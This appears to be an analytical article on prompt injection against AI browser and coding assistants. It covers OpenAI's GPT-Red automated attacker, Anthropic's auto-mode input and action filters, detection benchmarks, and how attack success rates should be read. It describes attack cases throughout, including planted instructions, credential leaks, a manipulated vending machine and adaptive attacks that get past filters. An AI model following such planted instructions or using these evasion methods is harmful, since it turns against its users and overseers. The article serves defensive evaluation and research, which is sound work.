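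Training on the full set harmed the model's general performance less. On questions typical of ChatGPT use, the original GPT-5 Mini won 71% of comparisons with o1, an older OpenAI model, and the retrained version won 66%. A score for how well the style of the answers matched users' preferences fell from 0.46 to 0.40, while results on difficult science and mathematics questions held steady. OpenAI's announcement lists all these figures under the heading "No capability regressions", though the paper reports slight ones. None of these tests measures how often an assistant correctly completes a purchase or fills in a form, where a browser user would notice any decline.

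### OpenAI's automated attacker

For Atlas, OpenAI automated red-teaming, the practice of attacking one's own system to find its weaknesses. Its December 2025 post describes a cycle:

1. A language model trained as an attacker proposes a planted instruction with a harmful goal, such as sending an email or making a bank transaction.
2. A simulator runs the browser assistant as if it had come across this text, and returns a record of the assistant's reasoning and actions.
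3. The attacker uses the record to revise its proposal and runs the simulation again, several times, before settling on a final version.
4. Reinforcement learning rewards the attacker for success, so it becomes better at finding attacks.
5. OpenAI trains a new version of the assistant's model against the attacks, giving priority to those that currently work. It also uses the records to improve monitoring, the safety instructions the model receives, and other safeguards around it.

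According to OpenAI, the attacker could lead the assistant through harmful tasks that took tens or even hundreds of steps. The attacker also found strategies that had not appeared in the company's human red-teaming or in outside reports.

The resignation letter to the user's chief executive came from this process. OpenAI retrained the model on what the attacker had found and released it to all Atlas users. It did not publish attack success rates from before and after the update, so outsiders could not tell how much safer the assistant had become.

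OpenAI has since expanded the method. *GPT-Red* (2026) describes an attacker that OpenAI trained with as much computing power as some of its largest training runs of this kind. GPT-Red practised against a varied group of defending models that were learning at the same time. It earned rewards for successful attacks, while the defenders earned theirs for resisting and completing the original task, so a defender could not do well by refusing to work. In each scenario, GPT-Red controlled only certain text, such as the body of an email or a banner on a web page. It used that text to pursue a harmful goal, such as getting the model to upload sensitive data to an external server, according to The Hacker News (2026).

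To test GPT-Red on unfamiliar scenarios, OpenAI recreated an earlier red-teaming contest with GPT-5.1 as the target. GPT-Red found a successful attack in 84% of the scenarios, compared with 13% for human testers. A product that has withstood human testers may therefore still have many weaknesses that an automated search would find.

OpenAI used GPT-Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6, which it released in the summer of 2026, and continued the approach with GPT-6 Astra in September. It reports that training on these attacks did not affect the model's normal capabilities or make it refuse legitimate requests by default.

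### Why training does not set an upper limit

Training improves a model's behaviour most reliably on attacks that resemble those it was trained on. After Guo and colleagues trained GPT-5 Mini, its score rose from 44% to 100% on OpenAI's own collection of prompt injections, which were similar to the ones found against Atlas. Its score on CyberSecEval 2, a public test from other researchers, rose only from 88% to 91%, though it had less room to improve.

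Even the perfect score applied only to a fixed list of attacks. The researchers also stopped changing the improved model and trained a new attacker against it. The attacker rarely succeeded at first, but it gradually succeeded more often as it learned.

GPT-6 Astra's results follow a similar pattern. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that GPT-Red's indirect attacks succeeded 0.21% of the time, down from 3.77% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Using attacks from its own contests, the security company Gray Swan estimated that at least one of 15 attempts would succeed in 8.5% of scenarios, down from 27.0%. Repeated attempts explain only part of the gap between the two tests, because 15 attempts with an average success rate of 0.21% could produce a success in at most about 3% of scenarios. Gray Swan's attacks, which also covered coding and other tools, must have succeeded more often per attempt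 than OpenAI's.

Results for direct attacks can make a browser assistant look safer than it is. OpenAI's July announcement reported that GPT-5.6 Sol failed on only 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct prompt injections. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) pointed out that the failure rate was much higher for attacks that arrive through tools and outside content, as instructions planted in web pages do. Some familiar direct attacks also still worked. An early version of GPT-Red discovered a type of attack that succeeded more than 95% of the time against GPT-5.1. Later training reduced this rate for GPT-5.6 Sol, but OpenAI says only that it is now below 10%.

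Developers also have to repeat the work for each model. OpenAI had trained every production model since GPT-5.3 with the help of GPT-Red's predecessors, yet the finished GPT-Red could break nearly every model up to and including GPT-5.5. Resistance can even decline from one model to the next. According to Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026), OpenAI found that the GPT-6.2 models had become worse at resisting jailbreaks, which are prompts users write to get forbidden help from a model, and responded by adjusting what the models refuse. Jailbreaks differ from planted instructions, but developers train models to resist both, and neither kind of resistance carries over automatically to the next model.

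Attackers also adapt. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) reports that simple commands on web pages have become less effective as models have improved, and that the most effective attacks increasingly resemble social engineering. It describes an email attack on ChatGPT, which outside researchers reported in 2025, that used a plausible but invented business reason and worked half the time in testing. More training may help a model notice that such a story is suspicious, but the model would still need a record to check the story against. OpenAI expects a sufficiently intelligent model to resist social engineering better than a person would, but says that using one may not always be feasible or affordable.

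### Can faster repairs make attacks too expensive?

OpenAI argues that quickly finding attacks and fixing the weaknesses they exploit makes attacks harder and more expensive to carry out, but it does not claim that retraining will eliminate the problem. It has some advantages over outsiders, because its in-house attacker can see reasoning that the company hides from users, its staff know the defences, and it can spend far more on computing. It can also release a repaired model to all users at once, as it did with Atlas.

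There is evidence that training makes these attacks harder. Guo and colleagues paid 127 remote workers to attack GPT-5 Mini and its retrained version. The workers who succeeded at a task usually split a $510 bounty, and all of them could revise their attacks after each response. About 1.5% of attempts succeeded against the original model and 0.4% against the retrained one. Workers still succeeded against the retrained model on 11.7% of the tasks they took on, down from 36.2% with the original. These tasks involved conflicting instructions in a chat, which are simpler than attacks on a browser assistant.

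Making an attack four times as expensive to find may stop someone who wants to defraud one user of a small sum, but it is less of an obstacle to someone who can use the same attack on thousands of assistants before OpenAI notices. How long the attack keeps working matters more to that attacker, and the cycle can shorten that time only for attacks that OpenAI discovers itself or detects in use.

Inside knowledge may also be a smaller advantage than OpenAI suggests. In another test, GPT-Red attacked an AI-run vending machine in OpenAI's office without full knowledge of its model or software. It had a description of the system and practised on a close simulation. It then got the real machine to cut the price of an expensive item to $0.50, order a new item worth over $100 and offer it for $0.50, and cancel another customer's order. OpenAI doesn't give the public access to GPT-Red, but an outsider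 with a comparable model could practise on a browser assistant by opening an ordinary account.

In a March 2026 post on designing agents, OpenAI reports that most of the attacks it knows of against ChatGPT fail because the trained model refuses. It still recommends against relying on training alone, and suggests designing systems so that a successful manipulation can do only limited damage. It gives the example of an employer that uses a separate system to limit the refunds a customer-service worker can give.

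## Filters on what the assistant reads and does

Besides training the model, developers add separate checks. An input filter screens content before the model acts on it, and an action filter can block the model's chosen action before the software carries it out. Either can stop an attack that would have worked on the model alone. But most of these filters are trained models too, and Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* warns that any defence based on probabilities will miss some attacks.

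Anthropic has described in unusual detail a pair of filters that protect Claude Code, a programming assistant that reads files and web pages and runs commands on the user's computer. By default, Claude Code used to ask the user to approve each command. In "auto mode", which Anthropic introduced in 2026, filters do most of the approving instead. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) announced that new sessions on its individual and team plans would start in auto mode from August, and an October update extended the change to most Claude apps. The published figures for auto mode come from Claude Code, not from a browser assistant.

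### Screening content before the model reads it

The input filter in auto mode scans whatever the model's tools return, such as a file, a web page or the output of a command. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls this filter a probe. If the content looks like an attempt to take over the model, the software passes on the full text with a warning to treat it as suspect and go back to what the user asked for.

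Other systems withhold the page. In a test of BrowseSafe-Guard, a detector from Perplexity and two universities, the software replaced each flagged page with a notice, and the assistant continued without the page's content. A warning does less harm than withholding the page when the filter flags a safe page, but it leaves the decision to the model that the attacker is trying to redirect.

Input filters must use little compute because they run on everything the assistant reads. Anthropic's *Next generation constitutional classifiers*, which is about filters against jailbreaks, describes probes that read the model's activations, the numbers it computes internally while processing text. The model produces these numbers anyway, so reading them takes almost no extra compute. Anthropic also considers activations harder for an attacker to manipulate than the model's final answer.

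OpenAI is sceptical of filters that sort incoming content into attacks and ordinary text. It reports that they usually miss fully developed attacks, such as the email with the invented approval for a travel refund. It says recognising such an attack is as hard as recognising a lie, and the filter often lacks the context it needs.

Anthropic's results for its Chrome extension show how much the quality of the filters matters. The extension scans untrusted content for hidden text, manipulated images and deceptive buttons, and changes Claude's behaviour when it detects an attack. In November 2025, Anthropic compared the model alone, the safeguards from the extension's original launch and an improved set:

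| Model | Model alone | Original safeguards | Improved safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 13.8% | 10.7% | 2.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 13.8% | 10.8% | 1.9% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 12.0% | 11.1% | 2.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 8.0% | 7.6% | 1.4% |

The figures are the percentage of individual attacks that succeeded. Anthropic's automated attacker had 100 attempts in each test environment, so the percentage of environments where at least one attempt succeeded may be considerably higher.

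For Opus 4.5, the original safeguards changed the result by only 0.4 percentage points, which could be chance, since each figure is based on about 2,200 to 3,200 attempts. The improved safeguards prevented more than four-fifths of the attacks that had worked on the model alone. They also made the older Sonnet 4 safer than an unprotected Opus 4.5, so in this test better safeguards helped more than a better model. Anthropic had improved both the detection of attacks and the response to them, and the chart does not show the effect of each separately.

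### Reviewing actions before they happen

Many of Claude Code's actions skip the action filter. These include the use of tools on a fixed list that cannot change anything, such as file search. Edits inside the project folder also skip the filter because the user can review them later. The filter checks everything else, including commands, web requests and changes to files elsewhere on the computer.

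This filter is a language model that receives the user's messages and the actions Claude proposes, but not Claude's explanations or anything the tools returned. Claude's explanations therefore cannot sway its decisions, and it never reads instructions planted in the tool results. In OpenAI's example of the tax documents, a filter like this would receive the user's request to summarise unread emails and the assistant's proposal to forward documents to an unfamiliar address. It could reject the proposal without knowing what had prompted it.

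Withholding Claude's explanations and tool results provides this protection, but it also prevents the filter from checking where details came from. If Claude tries to cancel a job whose number the user never mentioned, the filter cannot tell whether Claude looked the number up or made it up. When Anthropic included the explanations and tool results, the filter was worse at catching actions that went beyond the user's request. When Anthropic withheld the user's messages as well, the filter missed fewer dangerous actions but blocked things the user had plainly asked for.

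The filter has more than twenty rules for what to block, such as destroying data, sending it outside or disabling security logs. It then considers a few exceptions and whether the user authorised the action. It treats anything Claude chose on its own as unauthorised. For example, a request to "clean up my branches" does not authorise Claude to delete a batch of them.

To save time and money, the filter works in two stages. The first gives a quick yes or no and leans towards blocking. If it flags an action, the second stage considers the same information again, this time with step-by-step reasoning. Anthropic measured three kinds of error in its March 2026 version:

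| | Harmless actions blocked (10,000 real actions) | Overeager actions missed (52 real actions) | Attempts to leak data missed (1,000 artificial attempts) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The second stage removes most of the false alarms but also lets more dangerous actions through. The 17% refers to cases where Claude went further than the user wanted with no attacker involved, so it is not an attack success rate. With only 52 cases, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere between about 9% and 30%.

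In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the filter detected the danger but treated something the user had said as permission. Anthropic tried rewording the filter's instructions but found no fix whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks.

In a later two-week trial, Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, inserted artificial attacks into records of real coding sessions. In response, Anthropic strengthened the filter, mainly by giving it more information about the user's environment, such as whether a code repository is public. The filter then missed 7% of Apollo's attacks, down from 12%, and part of the improvement came on attacks Anthropic had never had access to.

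When the filter blocks an action, Claude receives the reason and an instruction to look for a safer way rather than get around the block. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in one session, the software stops Claude and asks the user. These limits are meant to stop a redirected model that keeps trying to get the same result.

The design is harder to apply to a browser. A typed command usually shows what it will do, but a click on "Continue" can have almost any effect depending on the page. The filter therefore needs to see the page to judge the click, which exposes it to the attacker's text again. OpenAI's Safe Url avoids part of this problem by checking where information is going, and is designed to detect when something the assistant learned in the conversation would be sent to a third party. ChatGPT then either shows the user the information and asks for confirmation, or blocks it from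 being sent and tells the assistant to try another way.

### When both filters miss the same attack

Suppose an input filter and an action filter each miss 10% of attacks. If their mistakes are unrelated, only 1% of attacks pass both, but if they miss the same attacks, 10% still get through and the second filter adds no protection. The combined miss rate is the first filter's miss rate multiplied by the second filter's miss rate on the attacks the first one missed. On those attacks, the second filter may miss a much higher share than its overall miss rate suggests.

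Anthropic expects auto mode's two filters to fail in different ways because they receive different information. To succeed, an attack has to get past the probe and then make Claude propose an action that looks safe and authorised to the second filter, which doesn't receive the attack. Anthropic's work on jailbreaks offers some indirect support. Its activation probes and separate classifier each caught things the other missed, and *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) found that combining them improved detection.

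But filters can also share an assumption. In February 2026, an Anthropic researcher testing the company's defences tricked an employee into starting Claude Code with a malicious prompt that looked like routine work. Claude sent login credentials to an outside address in 24 of 25 runs. Anthropic explains that its model-based defences rely on what the user intends, so when the user enters the instruction, a filter has nothing unusual to catch. Another filter comparing actions with the user's request would not have helped. Anthropic concluded that only limits on which files Claude could read and where it could send data would have stopped the attack.

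An attacker who can test attacks against the whole system will keep only the ones that get past every filter, so the filters' average miss rates no longer predict much about how often that attacker will succeed.

### False alarms when attacks are rare

A filter also has to let ordinary pages through. *BrowseSafe++* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) is the largest test of this so far. It extends Perplexity's earlier BrowseSafe collection from 14,719 pages to 38,675 pairs of pages. Each pair consists of an attacked page and a copy without the planted instruction, so a detector can't score well just by learning which topics or layouts attackers prefer. In 32,187 of the pairs, the planted instruction came from a live website that a browser agent had read between September 2025 and September 2026. The researchers kept the instruction's wording and replaced private details in the surrounding page.

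They tested detectors on 9,175 pairs in several formats. The F1 score combines the share of attacks a detector catches with the share of its alarms that are correct, and 100 is perfect. The false-alarm rate is the percentage of clean pages it flags. On page code, some of the results were:

| Detector | F1 score | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|
| BrowseSafe-Guard | 98.3 | 1.4% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 91.6 | 14.3% |
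| GPT-5.5 | 89.3 | 21.0% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 86.5 | 4.0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 73.9 | 66.9% |

BrowseSafe-Guard is much smaller than the others, and checking 1,000 pages with it costs about $0.18, against roughly $19 to $181 for the leading general models. The researchers had trained it on other pairs from the same collection, which gave it an advantage. Its false-alarm rate was also higher in the other text formats, at 5.8% for the accessibility tree and 7.4% for a simplified text version. The researchers found the live examples with a classifier and a list of suspicious phrases, so the collection favours detectable attacks and leaves out those that neither method picked up.

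Half the test pages contain attacks, which makes the F1 scores look much better than a user's experience would be. On page code, BrowseSafe-Guard catches about 98% of attacks and flags 1.35% of clean pages. Applied to a million pages, these rates produce very different results depending on how many of the pages are hostile:

| Hostile pages | Attacks flagged | Clean pages flagged | Alarms that are real |
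|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2, as in the test | 490,000 | 6,750 | 98.6% |
| 1 in 100 | 9,800 | 13,400 | 42% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 980 | 13,500 | 7% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 98 | 13,500 | 0.7% |

The filter is equally accurate in every row, but if one page in 10,000 is hostile, more than 99% of its alarms are false because there are so many more clean pages to misclassify. Nobody knows the true share of hostile pages in ordinary browsing, and it probably varies a lot between a bank's own site and an open forum.

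Chen and colleagues built their collection from about 1.1 million different pages that a classifier had flagged or that contained suspicious phrases. Three language models checked these pages and confirmed attacks on only 5.3%. The classifier alone had flagged about 603,000 pages, so even if it had found every confirmed attack, about nine in ten of its alarms would have been false.

When a filter blocks pages, false alarms can keep the assistant from completing ordinary tasks. In a trial with an assistant based on Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, a small Google model, BrowseSafe-Guard blocked 6.9% of clean pages, and the assistant completed 91.2% of its ordinary tasks instead of 97.9%. Even auto mode's false-alarm rate of 0.4% per action gives a task with 100 checked actions about a one-in-three chance of at least one mistaken block, assuming the mistakes are independent. Anthropic tries to limit the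 disruption from each mistaken block, so that Claude usually loses one attempt and finds another way.

A developer can also use a sensitive first filter only to decide what needs a closer look, as auto mode's first stage does. *Constitutional Classifiers++* uses this method against jailbreaks. The first stage can flag more exchanges without annoying many users because it sends suspicious ones for further checking instead of refusing them. The system was about as robust as one that examined every exchange closely, but added less than a fifth as much computing.

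### Attackers who respond to the filter

Chen and colleagues also tested an attacker that could revise its planted instructions. On 1,024 tasks, the original instructions succeeded between 0.5% and 4.0% of the time against seven models. An automated attacker then had up to 64 attempts per task, with feedback after each failure. It succeeded on 31% of tasks against Claude Sonnet 5, 65% against GPT-5.5 and 79% to 95% against the other five models. These figures count an attack as successful if any one attempt works, so they are not comparable with the percentages in Anthropic's chart.

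Attacks that had to make the assistant take an action, such as altering a file or sending a message, were harder than those that only had to influence its answer. The harder attacks succeeded on 8% of tasks against Sonnet 5 and 29% against GPT-5.5.

BrowseSafe-Guard blocked 94.5% of the pages with the original instructions, but it was much less effective against the automated attacker. The filter lowered the attacker's success rate against Flash-Lite from 93.6% to 84.2% of tasks and raised the average number of attempts it needed from 10 to 17. For attacks that required a change, the success rate fell from 82.1% to 66.7%. In 182 of the 194 attacks of this kind that succeeded despite the filter, the assistant also completed the user's own task, so the user might not have noticed anything wrong.

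Text filters may also miss attacks that rely on a page's appearance. *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (Zhang, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) tested two agents against pop-ups that looked like ordinary notices, such as a request to sign in again. The button led to an attacker's page or download, but the screenshot did not show its destination. One agent received screenshots and a list of the page's buttons and fields, while the other received only screenshots.

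The benchmark measures how far each attack gets. "Diversion" means the agent reached the attacker's page, and "engagement" means it clicked or typed there. "Compromise" means it requested the attacker's file, typed anything into the false sign-in form or granted the permission before the defence stepped in. Typing meaningless text into the form therefore counts as a compromise, even though no password leaks. Direct downloads have no page to visit, so they count only towards compromise, which is why one defence has an engagement rate of 0% but a compromise rate of 24.3%.

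The compromise rates for three of the defences were:

| Defence | Screenshot and list, fixed attack | Screenshot and list, adaptive attack | Screenshot only, fixed attack | Screenshot only, adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 89.3% | – | 92.0% | – |
| WARD-2B | 87.0% | 92.0% | 91.5% | 96.1% |
| SnapGuard | 15.9% | 80.6% | 24.3% | 78.3% |
| DeAction | 70.4% | 74.1% | 60.9% | 88.3% |

WARD-2B and SnapGuard filter what the assistant reads, while DeAction filters what it does by comparing each proposed action with the user's task. In the study, an adaptive attacker knew how each defence worked and had up to ten rounds to revise the pop-up. Across all the defences tested, these adaptive attacks compromised each agent about 92% of the time.

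SnapGuard's good results against fixed attacks were partly accidental. Nearly all its alarms came from a check of image complexity, which plain borders in the screenshots often triggered. DeAction did respond to the agent's actions, but it also raised alarms in 43 of 60 runs on harmless pages with the first agent.

Zhang and colleagues then retrained WARD-2B on their own attack pages. The retrained version stopped every fixed attack but also flagged harmless pop-ups 38.9% of the time with one agent and 76.7% with the other. The researchers did not report testing it against new adaptive attacks.

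Both agents ran on Qwen3-VL-8B, a small open model that fell for most of these pop-ups without any adaptation, so the 92% figure is a poor estimate for a commercial assistant. The evidence about the filters is more useful because several failed to recognise an ordinary-looking notice that led to a harmful destination.

### An attack without a planted instruction

In August 2026, soon after auto mode became the default, an outsider tested it publicly. Johann Rehberger, who had earlier tested OpenAI's instruction hierarchy, asked Claude Code to summarise a web page he had prepared. *Claude Code can be hijacked by a web page* (Constantin, 2026) reported that Claude Code ran his code in 60% to 80% of attempts. These rates are rough because each sample had only five runs. Earlier that month, Anthropic had published an outside evaluation in which no attack on auto mode succeeded. Rehberger's success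 rate cannot be applied to browser assistants, because he tested a coding tool that can run programs on the user's computer.

Anthropic told Rehberger that the behaviour was working as designed. This is consistent with Anthropic's description of the system as reducing risk without eliminating it, but it is little help to a user who had only asked for a summary.

Willison (2026), in *Breaking Claude Code Opus 5 Auto Mode*, at first treated the result as a prompt injection, but corrected this after a reader pointed out that Claude had never followed a malicious instruction from the website. The danger was in Claude's working environment, so even a perfect filter for planted instructions could still have missed the attack. In a few runs, Claude noticed the compromise and tried to stop the attacker's program, but the action filter blocked that command. Rehberger recommends running unattended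 coding agents in an isolated environment with restricted network access and no access to the user's credentials.

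## What measured attack success rates show

An attack success rate is hard to interpret without knowing how the attacker worked, how many tries they had and which defences they faced. In one of Anthropic's browser tests, attackers planted instructions for Claude Opus 4.8 to follow. With no added defences, at least one of ten attempts succeeded in 63% of scenarios. With auto mode's two filters running, 0.08% of all individual attempts in the test succeeded.

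### Fixed tests and adaptive attackers

In a fixed test, the tester collects attacks in advance and runs the same ones against every system. This takes little work and treats all systems alike, but a model can learn to refuse familiar attacks and still follow a new one. An adaptive attacker revises the attack based on how the defended system responds, which is closer to what a determined criminal would do.

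In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), Milad Nasr and colleagues retested 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection. Most of the defences' developers had reported attack success rates near zero, but they had tested against fixed lists of attacks or weak automated attackers. Nasr and colleagues tailored their attacks to each defence and put far more effort into them, using several kinds of automated search as well as human attackers. Their attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences. The human attackers, about 500 people competing for $20,000 in prizes, beat all 12.

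The 90% figure is for individual defences, so it does not carry over to a commercial assistant that combines several. It does show that a near-zero attack success rate in a fixed test is weak evidence of safety. Chen and colleagues' trials support this, since their automated attacker succeeded far more often than the ready-made instructions did.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 reports two tests with Shade, an automated attacker from Gray Swan. In the computer-use test, where the model acts on what it sees on a screen, Shade refined its attacks directly on the test scenarios. In the coding test, Shade refined its attacks on earlier models, and Anthropic then tried them on the new ones.

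In the coding test, attacks succeeded in 7.03% of attempts against Opus 4.8 and 0.56% against Opus 5. Anthropic does not name the earlier models that the attacker had adjusted to. If Opus 4.8 was one of them, the comparison overstates Opus 5's improvement, because the attacker had not adjusted to Opus 5.

### Attempts and scenarios

The rate per attempt is the number of successes divided by the number of attempts. The rate per scenario is the share of scenarios in which at least one attempt succeeded. This second rate usually rises with the number of attempts, so it means little without that number. The news site VentureBeat reported an example from Anthropic's tests of Claude Opus 4.6 in early 2026. When the model used a graphical interface without safeguards, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time. By the 200th attempt, the rate had reached 78.6% without safeguards and 57.1% with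 them.

The per-attempt average can also hide large differences between scenarios. In the computer-use test of Opus 5, Shade made 200 attempts at each of 14 scenarios and succeeded in 0.54% of the 2,800 attempts, or about 15. All of those successes came from one scenario, so the attacker succeeded about 7.5% of the time there and never in the other 13.

The rate per attempt is more relevant when an assistant comes across a planted instruction once, and the rate per scenario is more relevant when an attacker can keep trying, for example by sending slightly different emails to the same inbox.

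### Anthropic's browser test

The browser test in the Opus 5 system card most closely resembles the products people use. Professional red-teamers created the attacks for its 129 scenarios, none of which Anthropic used in training. The model reads each attack in a screenshot or in the page's text, and a program checks whether the attack achieved its goal. Anthropic ran the models inside Claude Cowork, its assistant for office tasks, and allowed ten attempts per scenario.

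These are the results with "thinking" on, meaning that the model reasons in writing before it acts:

| Model | Successful attempts, model alone | Scenarios with a success, model alone | Scenarios with a success, auto mode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 31.5% | 81 of 129 | 1 of 129 |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 29.7% | 71 of 129 | 0 of 129 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 3.70% | 11 of 129 | 0 of 129 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.93% | 9 of 129 | 0 of 129 |

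More capable models did not always resist attacks better. Anthropic describes the recent Opus and Mythos models as more capable than Sonnet 5, yet Sonnet 5 had the lowest attack success rate without safeguards. Mythos 5 is better than Opus 5 at exploiting software flaws, but attacks succeeded eight times as often on Mythos 5 as on Opus 5.

The ranking of models changes from test to test, and smaller models are not consistently safer. In the computer-use test with thinking on, attacks succeeded in 2.25% of attempts against Sonnet 5 and 0.82% against Mythos 5. Thinking has no consistent effect either. It raised the success rate against Opus 4.8 from 17.8% to 31.5% in the browser test, but lowered it from 17.44% to 7.03% in the coding test.

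Sonnet 5's lead over Opus 5 also depends on the measure. Attackers succeeded at least once in 9 scenarios against Sonnet 5 and 11 against Opus 5, a difference so small that it could easily be chance. But within those scenarios, they succeeded in about one in eight attempts against Sonnet 5 and more than four in ten against Opus 5. An attacker who found one of Opus 5's weaknesses could therefore exploit it fairly reliably, which its overall rate of 3.70% doesn't show.

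Auto mode made much more difference than the choice of model. With both filters running, the number of scenarios in which an attack succeeded fell from 81 to 1 for Opus 4.8, the easiest of the four models to redirect. Users who turn auto mode off still have some protection, because Claude Cowork always runs the input filter. Anthropic left that filter out of the "model alone" results, so neither set of figures describes these users.

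These results aren't comparable with those from Anthropic's earlier browser test. In November 2025, attacks succeeded 8.0% of the time against Claude Opus 4.5 alone, compared with 31.5% for the later Opus 4.8. The earlier test used an automated attacker, and Anthropic counted only the attacks that reached the model. The 2026 test used attacks by professionals in environments chosen so that the attacks always reached the model. The higher figure could come from the harder test, a more vulnerable model or both.

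### What zero successes can establish

Seeing no successes in 129 scenarios does not mean that the true rate is zero. Suppose that each scenario independently has a probability *p* of containing a successful attack. The chance of seeing none in 129 is (1 − *p*)^129. The usual 95% limit is the value of *p* at which this chance falls to 5%:

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/129) ≈ 2.3%

If the true rate were 2.3%, a test of this size would produce no successful attacks about one time in 20, so the result is compatible with any rate from zero to about 2.3%. Dividing three by the number of trials gives nearly the same upper limit.

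The ten attempts in each scenario share the same page and task, so they are not ten separate pieces of evidence. Treating all 1,290 attempts as separate would lower the limit to about 0.23%, which the data do not support. Anthropic also recorded zero successes with thinking off, but that result does not double the sample, for the same reason. The single success against Opus 4.8 with auto mode is compatible with a true rate of up to about 3.6%, so the test does not show that Opus 5 is safer than Opus 4.8 when both filters are running.

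The limit applies only to scenarios like those in the test. Anthropic selected the 129 environments, so they are not a random sample of what attackers will try. Rehberger's attack on Claude Code, for example, did not rely on a planted instruction, so no one could have predicted it from any number of successful defences against planted instructions.

It also matters whether the red-teamers could revise their attacks against auto mode. Anthropic presents the browser test as adaptive, but it describes a curated set of environments with attacks already in them. It does not say that anyone adjusted those attacks after seeing what the filters blocked. If nobody did, the auto mode results come from something close to a fixed test, the kind that most of the 12 defences in *The Attacker Moves Second* had passed.

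The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* suggested that the zero attack success rate might mean the weakness is gone, but noted that the result holds only with auto mode on. This reading has some support, because professionals wrote the attacks and the filters stopped nearly all of them on four models, two of which were easy to redirect without the filters. A year earlier, no developer had published a browser result this good for a model so easy to redirect on its own.

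The evidence supports the narrower claim that attacks like these rarely work in Claude Cowork with auto mode on. With the input filter alone, Shade still succeeded against Opus 5 in 4 of 40 coding scenarios and 1 of 14 computer-use scenarios. Anthropic lists the browser result as one of several measurements and continues to add safeguards.

### The Gray Swan benchmark

Anthropic's browser test covers only its own models. To compare models from different companies, the system card uses a benchmark that Gray Swan built with the UK AI Security Institute, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, and several AI developers. The benchmark replaced an older Gray Swan test on which Claude models had done so well that the results no longer showed differences between them.

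The benchmark grew out of a public red-teaming competition described in *How vulnerable are AI agents to indirect prompt injections?* (Dziemian et al., 2026). Participants attacked leading models in 28 new scenarios involving coding, computer use and other tools. They tried to make the models do irreversible harm, such as leaking private data, destroying files or making unwanted payments. After removing duplicates, the organisers kept 1,130 attacks that worked well across different models.

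The figures below are the estimated chances that an attacker succeeds within 15 attempts:

| Model | Success within 15 attempts |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.0% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 2.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 5.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 5.9% |
| Muse Spark | 16.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 20.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 30.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 43.9% |

Sonnet 5 was the hardest Claude model to redirect in the browser test without safeguards, but it ranks last of the four here. Even among one company's models, the one that best resists one kind of attack may not be the best at resisting another.

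Attack success rates differ widely between companies' models. A single attempt against GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded 3.1% of the time, a higher rate than 15 attempts achieved against Opus 5. Anthropic tested its own models without extra safeguards and the others through their public services, which may have had such safeguards, so the set-up did not obviously favour Claude. It did disadvantage Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, which had taken part in the competition that supplied the attacks, and Anthropic warns against comparing that model's result directly with the others.

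OpenAI's later figures suggest that the gap has narrowed. In OpenAI's system card, Gray Swan estimated an attack success rate of 8.5% for GPT-6 Astra, down from 27.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol. But Anthropic's card reports 20.0% for Sol, also with Gray Swan's attacks and 15 attempts. If the test set-up alone can move a result from 20% to 27%, the ratio between GPT-6 Astra's 8.5% and Opus 5's 2.0% is not a precise measure of how much the models differ.

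The benchmark also uses a fixed collection of attacks, so trying 15 of them is different from revising one attack 15 times. The attacks were chosen because they work across models, which makes the collection a harder test than a list of old attacks, but none was designed specifically to defeat Opus 5.

### Repeated attempts

If every attempt had the same chance *p* of succeeding and the attempts were independent, the chance of at least one success in *k* attempts would be 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*. For Opus 5, a rate of 0.2% per attempt would give about 3.0% over 15 attempts, but the measured figure is 2.0%. The difference is much larger in some other tests:

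| Model and test | Attempts | One attempt | Expected if independent | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 5, Gray Swan | 15 | 0.2% | 3.0% | 2.0% |
| Opus 4.8, Gray Swan | 15 | 0.5% | 7.2% | 5.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Gray Swan | 15 | 3.1% | 38% | 20.0% |
| Opus 4.5, earlier Gray Swan test | 100 | 4.7% | 99% | 63% |
| Opus 4.6, graphical screen | 200 | 17.8% | almost 100% | 78.6% |

The Opus 4.5 figures come from The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, which also gives an attack success rate of 33.6% after ten attempts.

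The formula overstates the chance of at least one success because attacks are more likely to succeed in some scenarios than in others. Suppose two scenarios are equally common, and attacks succeed 10% of the time in the first and never in the second. The average rate is 5%, so the formula predicts at least one success in 79% of cases after 30 attempts. But the attacker nearly always succeeds in the first scenario and never in the second, so the share of cases with a success levels off at about 50%.

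Repeated attempts help an attacker less than the simple calculation suggests, because some situations seem to resist every attack in the collection. But in a vulnerable situation, each attempt has a higher chance of success than the published average.

All these results assume that the attacker can keep trying. Anthropic calls its adaptive tests deliberately permissive, because a real attacker usually doesn't know how the target has set up its system and risks detection with every attempt. That argument is fair for a company's private system but weaker for a consumer browser assistant, because anyone can practise attacks on one.

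### Newer models and pasted text

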